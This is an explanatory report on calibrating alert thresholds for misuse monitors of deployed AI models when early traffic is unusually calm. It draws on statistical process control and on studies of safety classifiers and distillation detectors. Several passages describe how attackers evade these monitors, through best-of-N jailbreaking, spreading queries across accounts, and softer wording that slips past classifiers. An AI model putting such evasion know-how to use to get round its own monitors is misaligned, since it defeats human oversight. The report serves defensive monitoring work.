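# Setting alert thresholds for deployed AI models when the baseline period was unusually calm

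## What a monitor of a deployed model watches, and what an alert threshold does

Monitoring a deployed AI model means measuring how people use it and how it behaves after release. Companies do this to catch misuse, such as fraud or attempts to build weapons, and to notice when a model stops working as intended. Testing before release cannot replace monitoring, because no set of test prompts covers everything millions of users will type. Much of monitoring relies on *metrics*, which are numbers that software recalculates every hour or every day, such as the daily count of conversations flagged for misuse. A metric's *baseline* is the past data that define what is normal for it, and its *alert threshold* is the value beyond which the monitor raises an alarm.

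A newly released model has little usage history, so its operators usually take the baseline from the first weeks of use, which can be unusually quiet. A *calm baseline* understates the level, spread or mix of events that normal later use will show. A threshold computed from it may trigger repeated alerts once use picks up. Nobody knows whether the threshold would catch real problems either, because none occurred while the operators were setting it.

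### From logged traffic to human review

Monitoring begins with a log of prompts and answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to let some business customers have nothing stored. Since June 2026 it has kept the traffic of its most capable models for 30 days, with exceptions for some organisations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards.

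Software then scores the traffic, usually with a classifier, a model trained or instructed to recognise a particular type of harmful content. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic can run several classifiers on a conversation while it is going on, each detecting a different type of harm. The software flags any conversation whose score passes a set cutoff.

Monitors then combine the scores of single interactions into metrics such as a violation rate, as Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, safeguards researchers at Anthropic, describe in their 2025 post *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. They note that a request to click a button on a website looks the same whether the user is testing software or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, so a score for each request cannot separate the two. To address this, they had a language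 model summarise every interaction and then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time. The method caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm their written instructions to the model had not specified.

Microsoft has described the later stages for the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud service. Its system scores each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether it is increasing and whether it looks intentional. Repeated attempts to break the model's safeguards raise the score. A language model may then review a sample of the flagged material, and a Microsoft employee may step in when the automated review's confidence is too low. Once these steps confirm what Microsoft calls "a threshold of abusive behavior", the company emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

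Human reviewers determine whether an alarm is real or false, but their capacity is limited. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up. Reviewers also see a skewed selection of conversations. At Anthropic, they can open retained conversations only through controlled routes, such as after an automated flag. Sumers and colleagues considered human review of unflagged traffic impractical at the scale of modern deployments, and it also raises privacy concerns. A provider therefore learns a lot about its monitor's false alarms but very little about what the monitor missed.

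### One conversation or a day's total

Thresholds apply at two points in this chain. One applies to the score of a single conversation and determines whether that conversation is flagged. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, reported one possible consequence of such a flag, a second-degree felony charge against a Florida woman who had told Claude about violent ideas. The other threshold applies to an aggregate, such as the number of flags in a day, and determines whether that day looks abnormal. Microsoft runs the two levels as separate systems. Its filters check every prompt and answer against configured thresholds in real time, while its abuse monitoring looks for recurring behaviour.

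Engineers can test a cutoff for single conversations fairly directly by running the classifier on thousands of conversations that people have already judged and counting its mistakes. A threshold on a daily total is harder to test because four weeks of operation yield only 28 totals, possibly none of them from a bad day. The calm-baseline problem therefore mainly affects thresholds on aggregates, and the rest of this report deals with those.

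The two levels still affect each other, because every flag on a conversation adds to the day's total. Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000. The daily count is about 100 without any misuse. If an update doubles the error rate, the count rises to 200 and looks like a surge in misuse, even though users' behavior hasn't changed.

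An aggregate means little without a baseline. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, complained that OpenAI's figure came without one. Comparing two periods shows a change but may not show its cause. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The 37% fall could be due to fewer abusers, weaker detection, or a change in who was signing up.

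The same pages give rare data on mistaken account bans. Anthropic reversed about 1,500 bans on appeal in the earlier half-year and about 1,000 in the later one, roughly 0.14% of all bans in each period. This is a lower limit on the share of mistaken bans, because only a small minority of banned users appealed.

### Twenty-eight quiet days

Suppose a provider counts flagged conversations every day for the first 28 days after a release, and the period is quiet. The daily counts have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their mean.

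Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 10. If flags arrive independently and at a steady rate, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, equals its mean, as *What are Control Charts?* notes in a handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A mean of 100 flags a day therefore gives a standard deviation of 10, the square root of 100. Real use is seldom that regular, which is one reason the 28 days may be misleading.

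Factories have long monitored quality with control charts, which plot a measurement over time between an upper and a lower limit. The limits usually lie three standard deviations from the mean, here at 70 and 130. The upper limit is meant to catch a surge of misuse, and the lower limit can catch a broken classifier, which usually lowers the number of flags.

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing that needs action has happened. A *miss* is a harmful event or change that raises no alarm. A threshold's *nominal false-alarm rate* is the rate it was designed to have, and its *realised false-alarm rate* is the rate it has in use. If the counts follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a day has a 0.27% probability of falling outside the three-deviation limits by chance, and this is the nominal rate.

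The average time between false alarms is one divided by the daily false alarm rate. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, an online text on statistical process control, does this same calculation, dividing 1 by 0.0027 to get about 370. The provider should therefore expect one false alarm in about 370 days, or roughly one a year. Likewise, the average delay before a real change sets off an alarm is one divided by the daily chance of an alarm after the change.

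The table applies this to the example, with limits at 70 and 130 and with wider limits at 60 and 140. The standard deviation stays at 10 throughout.

| True daily mean | Average wait for an alarm, limits 70 and 130 | Average wait for an alarm, limits 60 and 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (as in the baseline) | 370 days | about 15,800 days |
| 110 | 44 days | about 740 days |
| 120 | 6 days | 44 days |
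| 130 | 2 days | 6 days |

Wider limits nearly eliminate false alarms but make the monitor much slower to respond. With limits at 60 and 140, it would take six weeks on average to detect a lasting 20% rise in flagged conversations.

The meaning of the row for a mean of 110 depends on where the extra ten flags a day come from. If they come from a fraud ring, 44 days is the average delay before the monitor reacts, and a ring that stops after two weeks has about a 72% chance of never setting off an alarm. If they come from chemistry students at the start of term, whose harmless questions confuse the classifier, 44 days is the average time between false alarms, and the actual false alarm rate is about 2.3% a day against a nominal 0.27%. The daily counts follow the same distribution in both cases, so only a reviewer who looks into the flagged conversations can tell which has occurred.

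A first month without false alarms is also weak evidence that the threshold produces them at the nominal rate of 0.27% a day. The chance of getting through 28 days without one is 93% at that rate, and still 46% at ten times that rate. Even a threshold that performs as designed will produce false alarms at irregular intervals, with about a 24% chance that the first arrives within 100 days.

Setting limits three standard deviations from the centre line is a convention. NIST's handbook calls the error rate behind it "purely arbitrary" and says the choice depends on the risk that management will accept. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course tells students that there is nothing magic about the number, and that the limits should depend on the costs of false alarms and undetected faults. The handbook also warns that a process can change without any point crossing the limits. If 25 of 30 points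 lie above the centre line and the last five lie below it, for example, something has probably changed.

### What practitioners told NIST

Providers publish little about how they choose their thresholds. Microsoft's description of its abuse monitoring mentions a threshold but doesn't give its value. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it compares signs of abuse, such as spikes in an account's activity, with typical usage, but did not say what period it treats as typical.

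Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give a broader picture in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published in March as report AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a large one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. Rao and colleagues report over 250 participants in total, but the attendance they list for the three sessions (33, 26 and 157) adds up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from citations and workshop suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same scheme.

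They list "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap, which they define as an area that is under-explored or gets too little attention. Participants asked whether anyone had established baselines, and they wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review. The entry contains no recommended method, no figure and no reference to a paper. It appears under whether a system continues to work as intended, separate from security and misuse, but a daily count of flagged conversations needs a baseline and a threshold just as much.

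Participants also complained that it is unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". This affects the choice of threshold, because a team cannot work out the consequences of a false alarm until it has decided how it will respond to alarms.

Other entries explain why the gap is hard to close. Measuring a realised false-alarm rate or miss rate requires establishing what happened on each day, and participants reported a lack of reliable reference data for checking a system's outputs. One paper in the review describes such labels for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants also had trouble detecting gradual drift in performance. They disagreed or were undecided about how often to measure and how to divide the work between automated and human checks. One asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous. One participant said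 that the field ignores the uncertainty in its own measurements.

This is evidence about what practitioners find difficult. Rao and colleagues did not count how many providers set thresholds or test how well those thresholds perform. They worked from notes instead of recordings, and their literature search ended in June 2025. Some companies may have good methods that they keep private. Still, the workshops included model developers, companies that deploy the models, and outside evaluators, so a settled public method would probably have come up if one existed.

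Some of what they lack may exist in other fields. Rao and colleagues suggest that useful research on monitoring may be overlooked because it isn't about AI, and one participant said that finance already has "refined threat models to find indicators of harm".

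## Why early usage understates normal variation

Operators can partly foresee how the first weeks after a release will differ from later use. Fewer people use the model, many are only trying it out, and few have built a daily routine, a business or a scam around it. A baseline from that period can be calm because its values are low, because they vary little, or because whole classes of event are missing. Each of these distorts a threshold differently, and correcting one does not correct the others.

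### Low level, narrow spread and missing events

The baseline level is low if the metric averages less during the baseline period than it will in normal later use. In the example of 28 quiet days, the mean was 100 flags a day and the limits were 70 and 130. If the number of users doubles and their habits stay the same, the mean rises to 200 and almost every day sets off an alarm.

Operators can avoid this by tracking a rate, such as flags per million conversations. But a rate varies less by chance as volume grows, so limits set at low volume become too wide. At one million conversations a day, a rate of 100 flags per million has a standard deviation of 10. At six million a day, the same rate gives 600 flags with a standard deviation of about 24, or about 4 per million. Limits left at 70 and 130 per million are then more than seven standard deviations from the mean. If chance is the only source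 of variation, they will almost never raise a false alarm, but a lasting 20% rise in the rate will take about 80 days to detect, compared with six at the lower volume.

A narrow spread means the average is right but daily swings are smaller than they will be later. If the mean stays at 100 and the standard deviation grows from 10 to 15, limits at 70 and 130 are two standard deviations from the mean instead of three. False alarms then come every 22 days on average rather than every 370. At a standard deviation of 20, they come about once a week.

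One cause of such growth is that users begin to act in groups. A teacher sets an assignment and a whole class asks the same question, or a company runs a script from several accounts. If flags arrive in batches of four instead of one at a time, and the batches are independent, the variance becomes four times the mean. The daily average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 20.

Missing events are harder to correct for, because they can't be detected from the baseline's mean or standard deviation. A quiet month may contain no exam season, election, major new feature or organised attack. The first harmless event of a new type is likely to cause false alarms. If the baseline contains no harmful events, the threshold's power, meaning its chance of catching real trouble, is unknown. The waiting times in the previous section assumed that trouble would add 10, 20 or 30 flags a day, but a baseline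 without an attack can't show which of these figures, if any, is realistic.

### What zero events can rule out

A period with no harmful events puts an upper limit on how common they are, though often a weak one. If each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of producing the event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after zero events in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the event's probability is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

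If reviewers checked a million conversations and found no attempt to build a weapon, the true rate could still be three per million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 300 attempts a day. By the same rule, after 28 days without a serious incident, the upper bound on the share of days with one is about 10%, so incidents on three days a month would still be consistent with the record.

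The rule assumes independent trials, and conversations often aren't independent. If one person tries the same attack in 500 conversations, those don't count as 500 trials. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), one monitor raised no false alarms in 960 test windows, each a sample of one week's accounts. If the windows were independent, that would put the false-alarm rate below 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share users and topics. With weeks as the trials, the upper bound is about 12%.

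The rule also holds only if the monitor catches every event. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, or 600 attempts a day on the same large service. The bound also applies only while conditions stay as they were during the count. Forecasting how often rare behaviours will appear at a larger scale requires further assumptions, which the section on extreme-value statistics covers.

### How use changes after launch

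The best public figures on changing use come from OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which counted messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans and used language models to classify a random sample of about a million. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the daily total rose from 451 million to 2,627 million. Work messages grew from 213 million to 716 million a day and non-work messages from 238 million to 1,911 million, so the non-work share rose from 53% to 73%.

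A change in the mix of messages can set off alarms even when the monitor tracks a rate. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags ten in every million non-work messages and five in every million work messages. With the message counts above, it would produce about 3,400 false flags a day in June 2024 and about 22,700 a year later. The rate would rise by only 13%, from 7.6 to 8.6 per million messages. But the rate varies so little by chance on a service of this size that limits three standard deviations from the June 2024 rate would be only 5% away from it, and the new mix would exceed the upper limit every day without any misuse.

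Chatterji and colleagues attribute the change mainly to existing users changing their habits, and less to new users with different interests. An operator therefore cannot keep a baseline valid just by following the same group of customers. The mix of users also changed. Among active users with a recognisably gendered first name, about 80% had a masculine one in the first months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, compared with 48% by June 2025.

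New features add types of use that an older baseline hardly contains. Multimedia requests rose from 2% to just over 7% of ChatGPT use, while technical help fell from 12% to about 5%, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*, a trade-press report on the same research. Multimedia requests spiked in April 2025, after OpenAI released a new image generator.

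The classified messages behind these figures start in May 2024, a year and a half after launch. They show that use kept changing in a mature product, but not how the first weeks compared with later ones. The sample also leaves out banned accounts and deleted conversations, where much of the misuse would be. It does document a shift in ordinary use, which is what causes false alarms.

The direction and timing of such shifts differ between populations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title, covers conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In Brazil, use went from a nearly even split between work and other purposes in early 2023 to about 80% non-work. In the other three countries, the split has been stable since mid-2024. A provider can't assume that usage has settled in one market because it has settled in another.

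The median can also stay stable while the extremes change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

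An alarm for runs longer than 25 minutes would at first have fired on fewer than one run in 1,000. Three months later, more than one run in 1,000 lasted over 45 minutes, so an even larger share would have triggered the alarm. A monitor of median run length would have shown nothing unusual. The increase was smooth across model releases, so an operator who reset thresholds only when a new model came out would also have missed it.

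Early usage may understate normal variation partly because users need time to develop new habits. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A newly launched product has no users with 750 sessions, so its baseline cannot include their behaviour.

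User growth can also reduce extreme values. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the larger and more varied user base may have contributed, along with a return from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. This evidence comes from one company's coding product, and neither Anthropic nor Chatterji and colleagues report how counts of flagged conversations changed.

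### Early thresholds on later weeks

Khilar, an independent researcher, tested what happens when an operator sets a threshold using data from early weeks and then doesn't change it. The monitors look for distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy. The rival can spread its queries over many accounts so that each account looks like an ordinary user's. Every week, the monitors search for a group of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way, score that group and raise an alarm if the score passes the threshold.

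The data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each anonymised internet address as an account and used about a million English messages from 98,331 addresses, covering 56 weeks from April 2023 to April 2024. Khilar tested the monitors on the last 24 weeks, with and without simulated distillation campaigns. The runs without campaigns make it possible to count false alarms.

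Thresholds set once on early weeks fired on 12% of later clean weeks, against a nominal 1%. Khilar attributes this to individual users in later weeks who were more extreme than any in the calibration weeks, and to each week's traffic as a whole drifting far from any fixed reference. In an earlier version of the test, with a nominal rate of 5% and eight test weeks, early thresholds fired on 18.8% of windows with 100 accounts and 56.2% of windows with 500, which suggests that the problem grows with the number of accounts.

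An operator with little history can use a standard shortcut and build artificial normal weeks by drawing individual accounts at random from past traffic. This also understates normal variation, because it breaks up groups of users who act together, such as students with the same homework deadline, and so produces weeks that are calmer than any real one.

Khilar had more success with whole past weeks. This method compares each week's traffic with the four weeks before it and sets the threshold from the scores of complete earlier weeks, either the last eight or all of them. It keeps groups intact and removes most slow drift from the comparison. But when Khilar used the last eight weeks and monitored all of a week's active accounts together, only one detector stayed within the nominal 1% false alarm rate, at 0.7%. The others ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%. The successful detector calculates a ratio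 within a single group of accounts, so changes in the total number of users mostly cancel out. The worst one measures the share of traffic from the busiest accounts.

By then Khilar had repeatedly adjusted the design after seeing results on the same 24 weeks, which could make it look better than it was. So Khilar froze the procedure, wrote down 13 predictions, and ran the procedure once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The thresholds came from all earlier weeks, starting with 31 weeks of history. The three main detectors had false-alarm rates of 1.8% to 1.9%, and Khilar advises providers to budget for about twice the nominal rate. The 12% and these rates come from different periods, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of how much the better method helps.

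The frozen test also showed a change in ordinary users. To measure how closely accounts moved together, Khilar divided the strength of the strongest pattern shared across accounts in a week by the strength of the strongest pattern after that week's queries were shuffled between accounts. A ratio of 1 means no more coordination than chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones.

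Underestimating normal variation affects misses as well as false alarms, because a monitor can only single out a campaign that is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users. In the later weeks, two of the three detectors caught none of the campaigns that mixed their queries with natural ones, down from 21% for one and about 40% for the other. The third, which compares only the direction in which accounts deviate, not how far, still caught 50% to 57%. A provider that had measured detection rates during the earlier period would have overestimated two of the three detectors, even after properly updating the thresholds.

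The study is the closest available test of the calm-baseline problem, but it is small and has a single author. Only two or three of the 17 final weeks contained any false alarm, so the rates rest on very few events. The early weeks were the start of a public log and did not follow a model's release. The monitors looked for coordinated topics rather than counting daily flags. Windows in the main tests held at most 364 accounts, whereas a large provider has hundreds of thousands or more.

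WildChat is also consumer chat, so it may not resemble a provider's own traffic. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classified 61.1% of WildChat's Australian conversations as work-related, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global figures, though some of that difference may reflect Australia rather than WildChat. The direction of Khilar's main result is still easy to believe, because both causes, more extreme users and drifting traffic, also appear in the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

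### What it costs to loosen a threshold

An operator who gets too many false alarms will be tempted to loosen the threshold. Suppose the standard deviation in the running example has grown from 10 to 20, and the operator moves the limits from 70 and 130 to 40 and 160. False alarms return to one a year. But a fraud ring that adds 30 flags a day now goes unnoticed for 15 days on average, compared with two days under the original limits when traffic was quiet. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because the same increase is harder to detect in noisier traffic.

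The larger danger is that the loose limits stay in place after the noise passes. If the standard deviation falls back to 10 after the exam season, the same fraud ring would take about 740 days to set off an alarm at 160. Nothing would prompt the operator to tighten the limits again, because a monitor that raises no alarms looks the same whether it is working well or missing problems.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set single-prompt thresholds for seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Karne then used the same filters to select harmless prompts from another such collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. With their thresholds unchanged, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of these prompts, at least double the original false-flag rate.

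To bring the flag rate on the second pool back to 1%, Karne had to make the monitors so lenient that they flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts. The table shows the effect on 344 harmful requests that Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT model refuses when they are worded bluntly but answers when the wording is softer, so a request that a monitor misses can get an answer.

| Monitor | Missed at the WildChat threshold | Missed at the LMSYS threshold |
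|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

Every monitor missed more of the requests. WildGuard, which classifies prompts by their text, went from missing about half to missing three quarters. Llama Guard 3 changed little only because it had already missed nearly all of them. The two probes and Latent Guard, which use the Gemma model's internal activity instead of the text, also missed more.

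These misses carry over to daily totals. If attackers sent 300 such requests a day, WildGuard would add about 146 flags to the daily count at the first threshold and about 75 at the second. Llama Guard 3 would add about 20 and 12. An operator who loosens the cutoff for single conversations therefore also shrinks the increase that the daily threshold is meant to detect.

This comparison was between different groups of users, not different periods. In the LMSYS pool, 79% of prompts were in English, compared with 46% in the WildChat pool. The comparison resembles a provider setting thresholds on one group of customers and then opening the service to another. Karne's filters also removed conversations already marked as toxic from the WildChat pool, which made it calmer than the traffic it came from. Real traffic could contain more borderline material and produce more false flags than either pool.

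### When the threshold comes out too loose

A calm baseline tends to make thresholds too tight, but a small baseline can make them too tight or too loose. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on transcripts of AI agents at work, including some in which a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. They set each monitor's threshold on 58 harmless transcripts, aiming to flag 10% of harmless cases, and then checked it on 525 others.

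Of the 12 monitors listed for this test, 11 flagged between 8% and 13% of the new harmless transcripts. The twelfth flagged 1.3%, or about seven transcripts. It used Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B model first to pick out suspicious passages and then to rate them. This monitor caught only 54% of the harmful transcripts, although its few false alarms would look like good news to an operator. It caught 86% when its threshold was chosen on the test transcripts themselves to use the full 10% false-alarm allowance.

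Usage had not changed, since all the harmless transcripts came from the same artificial collection. The threshold was off because it depended on a handful of cases. Only about six of 58 transcripts lie in the top 10%, and even if no scores had tied, the realised rate would typically miss the target by about four percentage points. Many scores did tie, because each was an average of five ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, so a slightly different threshold could include or exclude a whole group of transcripts at once. When Pramod and colleagues redrew the calibration set 500 times, the realised rate averaged just under 11%, close to the target. But a provider has only one first month to calibrate on, and the rate from that single sample could be much further off.

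Four weeks of records contain only 28 daily totals. If the distribution of usage doesn't change and days are independent, any later day has a 1 in 29 chance of exceeding the highest of those totals, so a threshold set there has a false-alarm rate of 3.4%. Reaching 1% this way takes 99 days of records. A provider that wants a lower rate after four weeks has to assume a shape for the distribution beyond the values it has seen, usually by setting the threshold a certain number of standard deviations from the mean.

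## Thresholds set in standard deviations

The *sigma rule* sets an alert threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the baseline mean, and often a second one the same distance below it. Sigma (σ) is the usual symbol for a standard deviation. Control charts use the same kind of threshold. According to NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, they go back to a memorandum that Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories wrote in May 1924. The rule needs only the baseline's mean and standard deviation, so an operator can use it after a few weeks of records.

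### The rule and the tail it assumes

For daily values x₁ to xₙ, the baseline mean x̄ is their sum divided by n. The standard deviation s is the square root of Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1). The upper threshold is x̄ + ks, where the operator chooses k. In the running example, x̄ is 100, s is 10 and k is 3, so the upper threshold is 130.

To get a false-alarm rate from k, the operator has to assume a distribution for the metric, nearly always the normal one. If the metric is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance that a daily value exceeds μ + kσ is 1 − Φ(k), where Φ(k) is the share of the standard normal distribution below k. For k = 3 this is 0.135%, or 0.27% if values below μ − 3σ also trigger an alert. The rate holds in use only if the baseline estimates x̄ and s match the μ and σ of later traffic.

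If the later standard deviation is r times the baseline's, limits set k baseline standard deviations from the mean are only k/r true standard deviations away. For normally distributed data, the false-alarm rate is then 2[1 − Φ(k/r)], where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| k | Spread as in the baseline | Spread 1.5 times the baseline's | Spread twice the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
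| 2 | 4.6% | 18% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.77% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 0.09% | 1.2% |

The row for k = 3 matches the waits of 22 days and 7 or 8 days in the previous section. Doubling the standard deviation multiplies the false-alarm rate by a larger factor at stricter thresholds, about 50 at k = 3 and about 720 at k = 4. An operator who picks a large k to make false alarms almost impossible therefore depends even more on having measured the spread correctly.

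Standard practice can make a baseline calmer than the traffic it came from. In the procedure NIST describes, operators compute provisional limits from historical data, investigate the points outside them, perhaps discard some, and recompute the limits. Discarding a point is sound when the investigation finds a fault, but an operator who drops a busy day only because it looks odd removes ordinary variation. NIST also notes that "in control" means only that a process is predictable. If 20 fraudulent conversations occurred every day of the first month, the sigma rule would include them in the normal level.

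### A month is a small sample

The rule can fail even when usage never changes, because 28 days give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Suppose many providers have daily traffic that follows the same normal distribution, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and each sets three-sigma limits from its own first 28 days. One in ten would measure a standard deviation of 8.2 or less and, even with the mean exactly right, would average at least one false alarm every 71 days. Another one in ten would measure 11.7 or more and average about six years or longer between false alarms, and no provider could tell from its baseline which group it was in.

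Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, simulated this effect. Each run drew a baseline from a normal distribution, computed limits from it, and then drew new values until one fell outside. With 50 baseline values, the average wait for a false alarm was 1,106 observations, compared with 370 for correct limits. The average was higher because a few baselines with overly wide limits produced very long waits, while many others produced false alarms early. The standard deviation of the waits was 8,923. Quesenberry recommended at least 300 baseline values, or ten months of a daily metric, and found that estimated limits behave essentially like correct ones only at about 2,000 values, or five and a half years.

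Even 300 observations may be too few. In *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance*, Does, Goedhart and Woodall (2020) object that Quesenberry's figure does not account for how much results differ between users with different baselines. They report that some charts need closer to several thousand observations. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) makes the same objection to averages, because they do not show how often a single deployed chart will meet its false-alarm requirement.

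Does and colleagues prefer to widen the limits until the operator can be, say, 90% confident that the realised false-alarm rate is no higher than the nominal one. For normally distributed data, the standard way to calculate such limits is a tolerance interval. With 28 days and a target of 0.27%, k rises from 3 to about 3.7, and the limits in the example move to about 63 and 137. If the true standard deviation is 10, a lasting 20% rise in flags then takes an average of 24 days to set off an alarm, instead of six. The loss of detection depends on the chart, and Does and colleagues report only a marginal loss for charts that combine several recent days into one value.

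*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) describes a way to estimate how much to widen the limits when no formula exists. The operator fits a distribution to the baseline, simulates many artificial baselines from it, and measures how far the limits computed from them are from the correct ones. The formulas and the bootstrap both correct for bad luck in sampling, but they assume that the baseline and later data come from the same distribution.

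### Counts that vary more than chance allows

An operator with few records may calculate the standard deviation from a statistical model instead of measuring it. With the Poisson distribution, for example, the mean alone determines the limits. Real counts often vary more than this distribution implies, which statisticians call *overdispersion*.

*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* lists, for each of 20 weeks, how many patients arrived at major British emergency departments and how many of them were seen within four hours. The share seen within four hours ranged from 94.6% to 96.2%. With about 280,000 patients a week, the standard deviation under the binomial distribution, the usual model for such shares, is only 0.04 percentage points. The resulting three-sigma limits are about 95.2% and 95.4%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. No week falls outside limits calculated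 from the differences between successive weeks.

The problem gets worse as the number of conversations grows, because chance variation averages out but variation that affects many people at once does not. Menssen and Rathjens (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, give a formula for this effect. If a day has n conversations, each with probability π of a flag, and ρ is the correlation between any two conversations on the same day, the variance of the daily count is nπ(1 − π)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With a million conversations and an average of 100 flags, a correlation of three in a million, too small for an operator to notice by reading conversations, makes the last factor 4 and doubles the standard deviation.

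Traffic to language models gives some reason to expect correlation. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied billions of requests to models on Alibaba's cloud service. For one small general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. If those 29 sent equal shares and varied independently, each with a standard deviation in daily volume of half its average, their variation alone would give total daily volume a standard deviation of about 8% of its average. If flags rose and fell with volume, the standard deviation in the running example would be 13 instead of 10, and false alarms would come every six or seven weeks. Clients may also act together. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) studied a year-long record of 6.12 billion requests and found a popular model whose users suddenly became active at the same times in the middle of a month.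 They suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications may explain it.

Not all traffic behaves this way. Xiang and colleagues found that requests to two reasoning models arrived in a nearly Poisson process, and that the ten largest clients of one model sent only half of its requests. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted requests by the millisecond and found clear overdispersion only for the smallest models. These studies measured the timing of requests, mostly over seconds or minutes, so they show why daily counts of flags might be overdispersed but not by how much.

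The usual correction, proposed by the statistician David Laney, multiplies the model's standard deviation by a factor measured from the data. The operator subtracts the overall average from each period's value and divides the result by the model's predicted standard deviation. The factor is the average absolute difference between successive results, divided by 1.128. It is close to 1 when the model fits. For the emergency departments it is about 10.6, which moves the limits to roughly 94.0% and 96.6%. *The I′-chart* (2026) reports that the correction makes hardly any difference for low counts that follow the binomial distribution, so using it by default does little harm.

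Corrections for overdispersion treat all extra variation as harmless. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* describes an audit of 41 hospitals in which several stood out before such a correction. After it, one stood out as worse than expected and one as better. If some of the extra variation comes from real failures, or from real misuse during a provider's first month, the correction widens the limits to accommodate it.

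### Weekly cycles and persistent days

Many services are busier on weekdays, a pattern Nixon and colleagues found throughout their year of records. Suppose flags average 110 on weekdays and 75 on weekend days, with only Poisson variation around each level. The overall mean is still 100, but the standard deviation across all days is 18.7 because it includes the gap between weekdays and weekends. The upper limit becomes 156. If an attack adds 50 flags on a Sunday, the count has a 0.3% chance of passing that limit. A separate weekend limit of 101 would catch the attack 98% of the time.

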